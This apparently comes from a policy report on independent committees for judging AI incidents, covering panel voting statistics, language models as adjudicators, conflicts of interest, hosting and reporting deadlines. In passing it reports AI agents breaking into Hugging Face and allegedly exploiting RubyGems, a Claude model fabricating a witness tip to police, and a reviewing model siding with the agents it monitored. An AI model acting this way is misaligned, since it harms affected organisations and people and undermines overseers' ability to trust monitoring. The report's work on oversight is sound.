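Medical committees also mix specialties. The committee in *OCT-based vulnerable plaque features and MACE prediction in premature coronary artery disease*, a heart study whose outcomes included stroke, had two cardiologists and a neurologist. AI incidents vary more than heart patients do, so having staff draw a panel for each case from a large pool of adjudicators would probably work better than a fixed membership. Suggested panel members are listed in the table.

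| Incident | To judge conduct and cause | To judge harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company | Security and machine learning engineers | A specialist in investigating breaches |
| A user harms himself after a chatbot's advice | A machine learning engineer and a psychiatrist | A psychiatrist |
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | A statistician and a machine learning engineer | A specialist in recruitment and discrimination |
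| A driverless car hits a cyclist | A vehicle safety engineer | A trauma doctor |

A lawyer would join each panel at the end, to apply the rulebook to what the others have found.

Letting every adjudicator vote on every question can waste expertise. Suppose a security engineer is right 90% of the time about whether an attack took place, and two colleagues from other fields are each right 60% of the time. If the three err independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two colleagues sometimes outvote the engineer when she is right.

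Each technical question needs at least two qualified readers so that no answer goes unchecked, and some members can cover more than one field. The chair also has to check that the answers are consistent with each other. For example, a doctor may have assumed that a delay lasted six weeks when the engineer's logs show that it lasted two.

The charter should say whether the panel votes on each question or on the final label, because the two methods can give different results. Suppose an event is a control incident only if nobody instructed the action and the action crossed a limit:

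| Adjudicator | Uninstructed? | Past a limit? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers "yes" to each question, which makes the event a control incident, but two of the three adjudicators would reject that label. Voting on each question suits a mixed panel better than voting on the label, since its members are qualified to answer different questions. It also shows where the panel disagreed.

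### Two readers, a majority or a discussion

In the most common medical arrangement, two readers judge a case independently and a third settles any disagreement. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same verdict as a majority vote of three independent readers, provided the third reader does not know who voted which way. It also takes fewer readings. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently will disagree on 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the average case needs 2.32 readings instead of three.

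With more than two labels, a third reader may not settle a disagreement. One reader could call an event a cyberattack, another a loss of control and the third a failed test. The CLARICOR heart trial avoided this by making its third cardiologist choose between the two labels already given. That guarantees a verdict but rules out a third label that might be correct.

A faster version appears in *Self-reported recall and daily diary-recorded measures of weight monitoring adherence*, a study of heart failure patients. One committee member read each hospital admission, and the review ended there if that member judged that heart failure was definitely the reason or definitely not. Otherwise a second member read it, and if the two disagreed, a third read it and the full committee discussed it. This saves time on easy cases, but nobody catches the first reader's confident mistakes. If that reader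 is sure about 700 of 1,000 incidents and wrong about 5% of those, 35 errors enter the record unchecked.

The remaining option is for the whole panel to discuss each case and then vote or reach a consensus. Whether this improves on separate votes depends on how often the members make the same mistakes.

### How much a larger panel helps

If each member is right with probability p and errs independently, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

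accuracy of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 80%, this gives 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Now suppose that in some share s of cases all the members hold one common judgment, perhaps because they read the same misleading summary. In those cases the panel is no better than one person:

panel accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × accuracy with independent errors

| Members | Always independent | Share one judgment half the time | Always share one judgment |
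|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, no panel of any size can exceed 90%. Three members whose errors are independent do almost as well as that.

Adjudicators can make the same mistakes without influencing one another, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each adjudicator is right 95% of the time on two-thirds of incidents and 50% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 80%, but a majority of three is right only 83% of the time, because voting doesn't improve accuracy on the hard third. If a misleading case file lowers each adjudicator's accuracy to 40%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Contested incidents probably include many such cases.

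*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, by Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, examines how the number of assessors affects errors. If each assessor wrongly counts 10% of non-events as events, a majority vote of three independent assessors lowers the false-positive rate to 2.8%. If the three always agree, the rate stays at 10%.

Kahan and colleagues then simulated trials of 1,000 patients that would have an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect if every label were right. When assessors were wrong 20% of the time, that chance fell to about 40%. Using three assessors instead of one raised it from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between assessors was low (0.10), but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was very high (0.90). This correlation is equivalent to kappa, and published kappa values are often above 0.50, so they conclude that using more than three assessors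 will rarely bring much benefit.

They add that larger panels may help when the correlation is below 0.50. The two reviewers in the MIT pilot had a kappa of only 0.31 on severity, which is an argument for using five adjudicators on severity and three on clearer questions. But low agreement can also mean that the definition is vague, in which case rewriting it would help more than adding adjudicators.

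Kahan and colleagues suggest combining the judgments of one hospital doctor and two central assessors when nobody knows which kind of assessor is more accurate. Doing the same for AI incidents would give the developer a vote. However, their calculations assume that every assessor is blinded and makes similar errors in both treatment groups, and a developer judging its own system does not fit those assumptions. The committee can use the developer's account as evidence without giving the developer a vote.

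### When discussion does harm

Discussion can correct a group's errors. One member may have noticed a line in the logs that the others missed, or may know that a command that looks destructive only deletes temporary files. But Kahan and colleagues point out that a group may follow one dominant member, so that its members make similar errors. If that member judges poorly, the group can do worse than its members would have done alone.

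One deferential member is enough to lower the accuracy of a panel of three. If B copies A, they form a majority and C's vote no longer matters. When B copies A half the time, the panel's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 84.8%, the same loss as when all three share a judgment half the time.

Discussion therefore has to improve individual judgments enough to make up for the lost independence. If it leads all three members to share one judgment in half of cases, each member's accuracy has to rise from 80% to about 85% for the panel to do as well as separate votes. If they always share one judgment, accuracy has to rise to almost 90%. Kahan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations, where a very large rise in correlation could cancel out a small gain in accuracy but not a larger one.

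The simulations did not involve real panels, so they do not show how often a dominant member sways one. The nearest evidence is indirect. Asch's line experiments show that people may follow a group even when it is plainly wrong, and deference could also explain some of the agreement doctors reached after discussing missed diagnoses.

A committee can keep most of the benefit of discussion by voting first. Each member submits an answer with reasons, and staff circulate the reasons without names. Members discuss the case, the most junior speaking first, and vote again in private. Anyone who changes their vote states which evidence or charter rule prompted the change. If most changes move towards the same senior member's answer and cite no new evidence, the chair has a reason to disregard the discussion and rely on the first votes.

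### Reporting a split vote or a probability

A published label of "serious" may not show whether the vote was unanimous or a bare majority. Suppose an incident is as likely to be serious as not before anyone votes, and five independent adjudicators are each right 80% of the time, whether or not it is serious. A 5–0 vote for "serious" makes it 99.9% likely that the incident is serious. A 3–2 vote makes it 80% likely, the same as one adjudicator's opinion, because the two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's. If only 5% of such incidents are serious, a 3–2 vote makes it about 17% likely.

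Votes also leave out how sure each member is. In the table, five adjudicators state how likely they think it is that an incident is serious:

| Panel | Individual estimates | Vote | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 5–0 | 60% |
| Second | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 3–2 | 59% |

The averages are almost the same, but the panels need different remedies. Everyone on the first panel is unsure, so more evidence might help. Members of the second panel are confident but disagree, which suggests they read the charter differently or that one side missed something in the file. The committee should therefore publish the individual estimates, without names, next to the average.

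A forced label makes sense when someone has to act on it, for example by notifying a regulator. The committee can still publish the vote alongside the label. For annual counts, probabilities are better than labels. Ten incidents, each with a 40% chance of being serious, should add about four to the count of serious incidents, but forced labels would add none. Adding up probabilities works only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the incidents rated at 40% are serious.

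If an incident belongs in more than one category, a probability for a single correct category is misleading. MIT suggests that language models could instead score every category for relevance, and human adjudicators could do the same. The Hugging Face break-in might score highly as both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

### Language models compared with medical committees

Researchers have tested language models as adjudicators in heart trials, where the models' decisions can be compared with a committee's. An early test used INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines in people with heart disease. Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, applied a model developed in one health care system to 4,060 hospital admissions. It agreed with the committee on 87% of them (a kappa of 0.69). After further training on half of the trial's admissions,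 it agreed on 93% of those held back for testing, close to the 94% agreement between human reviewers.

The same group of researchers then tried leaving the hard cases to people. In *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues tested a model on the DELIVER trial, where it agreed with the committee on 83% of events. If humans had reviewed the 16% that the model marked as uncertain, agreement would have reached 91%. The remaining disagreements would all be on events the model was confident about, roughly one in nine of them (0.09 / 0.84).

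A later system, Auto-MACE, used OpenAI's o1-mini to judge the events and a second model to estimate confidence. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) compared Auto-MACE with the committee of a trial in 5,661 patients. The last column is calculated from the paper's published percentages.

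| Event | Cases | Share where the system was confident | Agreement when confident | Agreement otherwise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Death | 455 | 69% | 97% | about 61% |
| Possible heart attack | 659 | 46% | 89% | about 65% |
| Possible stroke | 167 | 81% | 88% | about 66% |

The system's confidence estimates evidently predicted well which cases it would get wrong. But they came from a model trained on events a committee had already decided, and a new committee on AI incidents would have no past decisions for training such a model.

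A few examples may be enough to adapt an existing system. Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (*Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, 2026) trained an algorithm on one trial and adapted it to another, EUCLID, using 20 suspected events of each type. The algorithm identified 86.4% of the events the human committee had confirmed, and GPT-4, working directly from instructions, identified 76.3%. When humans judged the 30% of cases about which the algorithm was least certain, the algorithm's figure rose to 95.6%. This overstates the combination's performance, because the cases sent to humans appear to match the human reference automatically.

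The estimated treatment effects in DELIVER, EUCLID and the Auto-MACE trial were similar whether a model or a committee supplied the labels. As with human committees, similar effects are little evidence of whether the individual labels are right.

### Where models make mistakes

Models do worst on the questions that need the most interpretation. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude models use unedited hospital records to answer 4,214 questions about heart patients. Two human specialists agreed with each other on about 98% of questions. The models' accuracy fell from 96% on simple questions, such as whether a patient had received a drug, to 62% on questions about when events happened. The study covered only 25 patients. Two of its four researchers work for the company that ran it, and the other two advise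 the company.

The models had instructions to decline when unsure, but declined only 1% of the time overall and 4.9% on questions about timing. Matheson and colleagues think this is because training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. They propose training models to give a range of defensible answers when human experts disagree.

Other tests have found similar trouble with timing. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the drug company Eli Lilly in which GPT-4 worked through a committee's guidelines step by step to decide whether deaths were cardiovascular. It matched the experts 68% of the time. A second language model scored its reasoning 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency but 0.31 for the accuracy of its timelines. An explanation can therefore be coherent and follow the rules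 but rely on wrong dates. Disputes about AI incidents often depend on dates, such as when a developer learned of a fault.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, trained a small model to screen 1,046 calls with heart patients or their relatives. It agreed with human readers on 93.7% of answers, but missed about one in nine hospital stays. It made some errors because it counted an operation before the trial as a new one, and others because speech recognition software had transcribed a similar-sounding word as "dead".

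Most of these tests used models that are now at least a generation old. A current model would probably score higher, but it is less clear that better models would make a better panel.

### Why several models are not several opinions

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of ratings then shows how many independent votes the panel was worth:

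9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. On two other sets of questions, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while typical values for human forecasters are between 0.1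 and 0.3.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method of reading it, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Their formula shows why:

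shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong on the same case from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting both error rates to 7% while keeping r at 0.36 lowers it to 2.8%. So a more accurate model can be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes.

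### Models that favour their own family

A model may also be biased towards text from its own maker. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers, after adjusting for quality. It also found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. Among models that judge images as well as text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a relatively strong preference for its own output and GPT-4o has a weak one.

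*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated judges' bias toward their own model family from real differences in quality by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers. All four families of open models gave their own family extra support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though no model judged its own answers. Much of this effect was associated with models finding their own family's text easier to predict.

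These experiments measured preferences between answers, and nobody has shown that a model is lenient about incidents involving its maker. Still, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, some of which ran on the same model. If familiarity is the cause, removing the developer's name from the case file would not help, because the agent's wording in the logs would still be familiar.

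Awuni and colleagues also found that judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. A committee that uses a model should therefore run it twice, once with the developer's account first and once with the affected party's, and send the case to a person if the label changes.

### What a model should not decide alone

A model can be a screener that decides what people read, a first reader whose label a person checks, or a tie-breaker between two people who disagree. Each role has different risks.

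A language model can screen millions of records that nobody would otherwise read, and adding a case that turns out to be minor to the committee's list does little harm. Dismissing a case is more dangerous because no adjudicator will see it. A screener that missed real events at the rate GPT-4 did in EUCLID would miss 24 of every 100 serious incidents. A person should therefore confirm any decision to dismiss a reported incident and read a random sample of the records that the model passed over.

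A model is more useful as a first reader, provided the human reader votes before seeing its label. Drug regulators have accepted a less strict arrangement for AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies. Pathologists look at both the biopsy and the tool's scores, accept or reject those scores, and remain fully responsible for the result (FDA, 2025). According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), readings by the tool and one pathologist vary less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. But some of that consistency could come from pathologists anchoring on the tool's score. The tool is locked, so nobody can change the model during a trial. A committee should likewise fix the version it uses and test any replacement on old cases.

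Breaking ties is the worst use of a model. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. If a third, equally accurate reader settles the disagreements, 89.6% of all decisions are correct. If a model settles them and is right only 62% of the time, 84% are correct. Auto-MACE agreed with the committee at roughly that 62% rate when Auto-MACE was not confident. A human tie-breaker would probably also do worse than usual on hard cases, but can ask for more evidence and answer questions about the decision.

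| Decision | What the model may do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to examine | Flag possible incidents | Check a sample of the rest |
| Whether to dismiss a reported incident | Recommend | Decide |
| What the logs show | Build a timeline with quoted passages | Check the passages and dates |
| Whether the incident is serious | Give a separate first reading | Vote before seeing it, and decide |
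| Which of two adjudicators is right | Point to evidence that either missed | Break the tie |
| What an unclear rule in the charter means | List possible readings | Choose one and record it |

The committee should also avoid using a developer's model to judge that developer's incidents. A rival's model avoids the family bias but could have other biases, and the committee may be unable to send it confidential logs. An open model running on the committee's own computers would keep the logs private, but it could belong to the same family as the system under review and may be less accurate than the best closed models.

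## Keeping the committee independent and within legal deadlines

People, like models, can have ties to a developer. A person may have a salary, shares, a research grant or a lawsuit that involves the developer. Even if adjudicators with such ties judge well, whoever loses will have a reason to reject their verdict. The committee also has to work within reporting laws that sometimes give developers only 24 hours to report.

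### How trials keep the sponsor at a distance

A drug company usually pays for adjudication in its own trial, so trials are designed to limit the influence of that money. Typically, the company hires a university research centre, which pays adjudicators a fee that does not depend on their verdicts. Doctors who enrol patients stay off the committee, or at least do not judge their own patients' cases. The centre collects the records, removes signs of which treatment each patient received and stores the votes, so that the company cannot choose what adjudicators see.

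The centre may still want the company's next contract. Illinois's new AI law leaves a similar gap for the auditors who check developers' safety practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A committee on AI incidents could avoid this by charging every large developer a levy and having its own staff assign cases.

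### The dispute over PLATO

PLATO compared AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older one, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients. The main outcome (heart attack, stroke or death from vascular causes) occurred in 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel. A blinded committee of 51 members reviewed more than 10,000 events.

Doshi (2024), in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, used FDA records to compare the hospitals' labels with the committee's. Adjudication had added 45 patients with heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. The researcher Victor Serebruany had alleged this in a 2012 lawsuit against AstraZeneca. Mahaffey, Held and colleagues (2014), in *Ticagrelor Effects on Myocardial Infarction and the Impact of Event Adjudication*, had published different totals that included heart attacks that did not count towards the main outcome.

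| Source of the counts | Labels | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Doshi | Hospitals | 504 | 548 |
| Doshi | Committee | 504 | 593 |
| Mahaffey and colleagues | Hospitals | 580 | 618 |
| Mahaffey and colleagues | Committee | 610 | 689 |

In the fuller count, the committee added a net 30 heart attacks to the ticagrelor group and 71 to the clopidogrel group. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 0.88 with the hospitals' labels, just short of statistical significance, and 0.84 with the committee's, which was significant. If ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, hospitals should have missed more of them in the clopidogrel group. But the hospitals' counts differ by only 6%, so this would explain only a small part of the gap between 30 and 71.

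Doshi also found 20 deaths on which the committee had recorded a major disagreement that it could not resolve, 17 of them in the clopidogrel group. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time, which raises the possibility that some adjudicators knew the treatment. However, searching a large dataset for anomalies involves many comparisons, and the chance of finding at least one result that unusual among 50 unrelated comparisons is about 12%.

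*Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreements between hospitals and the committee were roughly balanced overall. But among 211 that affected the main outcome, 139 favoured ticagrelor and 72 favoured clopidogrel. The paper gives the odds of this happening by chance as 1 in 485 trillion, but a standard calculation gives about 1 in 200,000. Two of its confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. The imbalance is still striking, but the paper is weak support for an accusation of bias. Serebruany's lawsuit was also of a kind that can pay the whistleblower a share of any money recovered.

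The trial's leaders accused their critics of cherry-picking. The US Justice Department closed an investigation in 2014, and a spokesperson later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025) announces a reply to Doshi by two Swedish researchers. Their evidence is about whether the drug works, so it does not settle whether the adjudicators were blinded.

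The dispute is also about control of the data. AstraZeneca checked the trial data at some sites, and outside contractors checked it at the others. In the four countries where only outsiders checked the data, patients on ticagrelor did worse than those on clopidogrel. The trial's leaders cited an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians" that found no reason to suspect the monitoring. Doshi discovered that one of them had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician, which their paper did not mention. The statistician replied that he had disposed of his financial interests in the company before submitting the paper. The pattern does not prove manipulation, because countries differ in many other ways. But if the records were wrong before a blinded committee received them, the committee could not have corrected them.

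Outsiders had to use freedom of information law to compare the labels before and after adjudication. A committee on AI incidents could publish both sets from the start, with the reason for each change. Anyone could then check whether the changes tended to favour one developer.

### Conflicts among AI experts

Kenneth Mahaffey and Claes Held co-chaired PLATO's adjudication committee and also led the analyses of adjudication in PURSUIT and STABILITY. Much of the evidence about committees therefore comes from people who run them. Finding independent experts is likely to be even harder in AI, where most people who can interpret an agent's logs work for developers, consult for them, hope to join them or campaign against them.

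Their ties also change quickly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, one to the California office that receives incident reports and two to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. The report discloses all these moves, and none of them shows bias. But a declaration of interests that adjudicators sign only on joining would soon be out of date. They should sign a new one for each case and include any job they are discussing with a potential employer.

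Excluding everyone with a tie could leave too few people. Suppose a pool has 80 experts and an incident involves company A. If 20 have recently worked for A, 30 for its rivals, and 10 others have sued or campaigned against AI companies, only 20 remain. If one in five of those is a security engineer, the committee has four to choose from when the case needs at least two. A more practical rule would exclude people who have ties to A or the affected party, or who have taken a public position on the incident, and require weaker ties to be disclosed to both sides. The committee could also recruit security engineers from banks or hospitals.

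On some arbitration panels, each side appoints one member and those two choose a chair. If the two appointees always vote for their own sides, the chair decides alone, and the panel is no more accurate than one person.

### Who could host the committee

A host employs the staff, holds the evidence and appoints the members. Each possible host has a different weakness.

| Host | Main advantage | Main threat to independence |
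|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can compel companies to provide evidence | Political pressure, or a wish to defend its own rules |
| Investigation board | Legal powers without a duty to punish | Investigators may defend their own theory |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Technical skill | Relies on developers for access and on donors for money |
| Industry body | Companies already share sensitive information with it | Developers fund and govern it |
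| Incident database | Accepts reports from anyone | Has little evidence beyond what is public |

Regulators can be too close to the industry they oversee. In 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Companies may also be less candid with an agency that can fine them. To encourage candor in US aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other staff.

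The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents but cannot fine anyone. Manufacturers help it gather facts because they know the aircraft, but they take no part in the analysis. The same arrangement would suit AI, where the developer usually understands the system best. The think tank CSET proposed an independent investigation agency for AI in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*.

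METR has shown that a nonprofit can investigate a major incident, but OpenAI decided what METR could see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how the companies use this agreement. An industry body could pass on warnings quickly, but outsiders would have little reason to trust its verdict on one of its own members.

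An investigation board would probably be the best host because it could obtain evidence without being responsible for punishment. Until a legislature creates one, a nonprofit could run the committee with money from the levy and evidence from a regulator. The incident databases could publish the committee's labels alongside their own.

### Investigating and classifying

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. It said governments should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. They should also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and more reliable ways of identifying which agent did what. Developers should have to preserve specified data. A pilot scheme should offer legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to companies that report early and candidly. Developers should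 also have to plan repairs, with follow-up checks, and the lessons should reach the rest of the industry.

GovAI argues that current rules fall short because the EU, for example, does not require an outside investigation even when a company reports an incident. But requiring one for "sufficiently serious" incidents means someone has to judge how serious an incident is before the investigation begins. A committee could make that first judgment quickly and review it when the investigators finish.

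Investigating and adjudicating require different habits. Investigators follow leads, interview staff and test theories. An investigator who has spent a month showing that a faulty permission caused an incident may find it hard to accept that the evidence is inconclusive. Adjudicators who did not collect the evidence can notice gaps and send the file back. Similarly, NTSB staff investigate accidents, but the board members vote on the probable cause.

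### What the deadlines allow

The EU deadlines in the table are those reported by Sidhu and colleagues and by Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. California's come from the text of its law on CounselStack, and New York's come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms the time limits in that state's amendment.

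| Law | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
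| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A full adjudication would take much longer, even on this fairly optimistic schedule:

| Step | Working days |
|---|---:|
| Collect logs and statements | 10 |
| Prepare and redact the case file | 4 |
| Vote on conduct | 4 |
| Reveal the outcome and vote on severity | 2 |
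| Discuss the case and vote again | 3 |
| Let both sides check the facts | 5 |
| Write the reasons | 3 |
| Total | 31 |

That is just over six weeks. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took about as long. Its report appeared 44 days after Hugging Face said it had cut off the agents' access. Collecting the evidence would by itself take longer than the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines allow, and the full process would run past all the fixed deadlines.

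The developer therefore has to make the first classification. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's reporting form will include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer waiting for the committee should still have to report on time. Illinois allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, so a later correction need not mean the first report was dishonest.

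If a company decides that an incident is not serious, the deadline may never apply. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not formally report the incident to the EU's AI Office. A committee could accept a referral from the researchers and give a first opinion on whether OpenAI should have reported the incident.

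### Provisional and final ratings

Nuclear regulators already publish severity ratings before they have all the evidence. They use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The next day, Japan's nuclear safety agency provisionally rated the accident at level 4. On 18 March it raised the rating to 5, treating three reactors as separate events. On 12 April it rated the plant as a whole at 7, the same level as Chernobyl.

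Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the last increase in the rating mainly reflected better estimates of the release. Japanese authorities put the release at between 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, while level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. The new rating also covered the reactors together instead of separately. Anyone who saw only the ratings might have thought the accident was still getting much worse in April.

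A provisional label for an AI incident should therefore include a range of severity ratings, the evidence still missing and a date for the next review. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network. The first notice could read "provisionally minor, possibly serious, until the hospital has checked its patient records; review in 14 days". Two on-call adjudicators could agree on this label within a day from a short summary. Officials could send warnings based on the worst plausible rating, but wait for the final rating before imposing a penalty.

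Each revision of a rating should state whether the event, the evidence or the charter has changed. The panel that sets the final rating should vote before seeing the provisional rating and include at least one person who did not help set it.

### Three dates in Philadelphia

The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows why a case file should record several dates. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a form and claimed to remember seeing someone matching the description. Police software marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

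| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---:|
| 18 July | The model sent the tip | |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 9 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 2 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. They heard about the tip after 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic discovered it. A deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last nine days, and shortening the first 72 would have required better monitoring.

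If the state deadlines had applied and started on 28 September, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. The deadlines almost certainly did not apply, since the tip hurt nobody and does not resemble the deception those laws cover. It is also debatable whether the model crossed a limit, because its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

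Delays can be much shorter after a targeted search. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July. A fourth incident had happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

The date of discovery can be contested, because a company might have a suspicious log for weeks before anyone reads it. In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer has learned facts that support a "reasonable belief", so a company could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The committee could record when the evidence first reached the company, when an employee first noticed it and when the company decided that it was an incident. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents "immediately", but that also leaves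 the starting point unclear.

### Appeals

Both the developer and the people affected should be able to appeal a final rating. The grounds could be new evidence, a factual error, a misreading of the charter or an undisclosed conflict of interest. A new panel should hear the appeal and vote before seeing the original result.

Unless both sides can appeal, the process can distort the record. Suppose a committee classifies 200 incidents, of which 100 are truly serious, and gets 80% of each kind right. Companies then appeal every "serious" label to a panel that is also right 80% of the time:

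| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious incidents labelled serious | 80 | 64 |
| Minor incidents labelled serious | 20 | 4 |
| Serious incidents labelled minor | 20 | 36 |
| Total labelled serious | 100 | 68 |

The number of wrong labels stays at 40, but the count of serious incidents falls by almost a third because nobody appeals the "minor" labels. People harmed by an AI system may not know that a committee has classified their case, or may not be able to afford an appeal. The committee could notify them and send a random sample of "minor" labels to the appeal panel. Requiring specific grounds for an appeal would discourage companies from challenging every label they dislike.

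### Publishing the reasons and keeping secrets

A published decision should include the label, the vote, the main evidence, the version of the charter and any dissents. Dissents help readers see whether adjudicators disagreed about a fact or a rule. NTSB board members can publish their dissents with the board's report.

State law may limit what a committee can publish. CalMatters notes that California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Illinois amendment does the same. Starting in 2029, Illinois will instead publish an annual summary without company names. A committee that works from these reports might need the developer's consent, or a change in the law, to publish a decision that names the developer. It could still put security details and personal data in a confidential annex, and say what kind of information it had withheld and why. The Illinois amendment requires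 developers to give a similar explanation when they redact the safety documents they publish.

Publicly naming the adjudicators in each case would help outsiders check for conflicts of interest, but might make members reluctant to rule against a possible future employer. The committee could instead publish the full pool and its members' interests, and give the names for a particular case only to the parties, who could object before the vote.

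### When a classification becomes evidence

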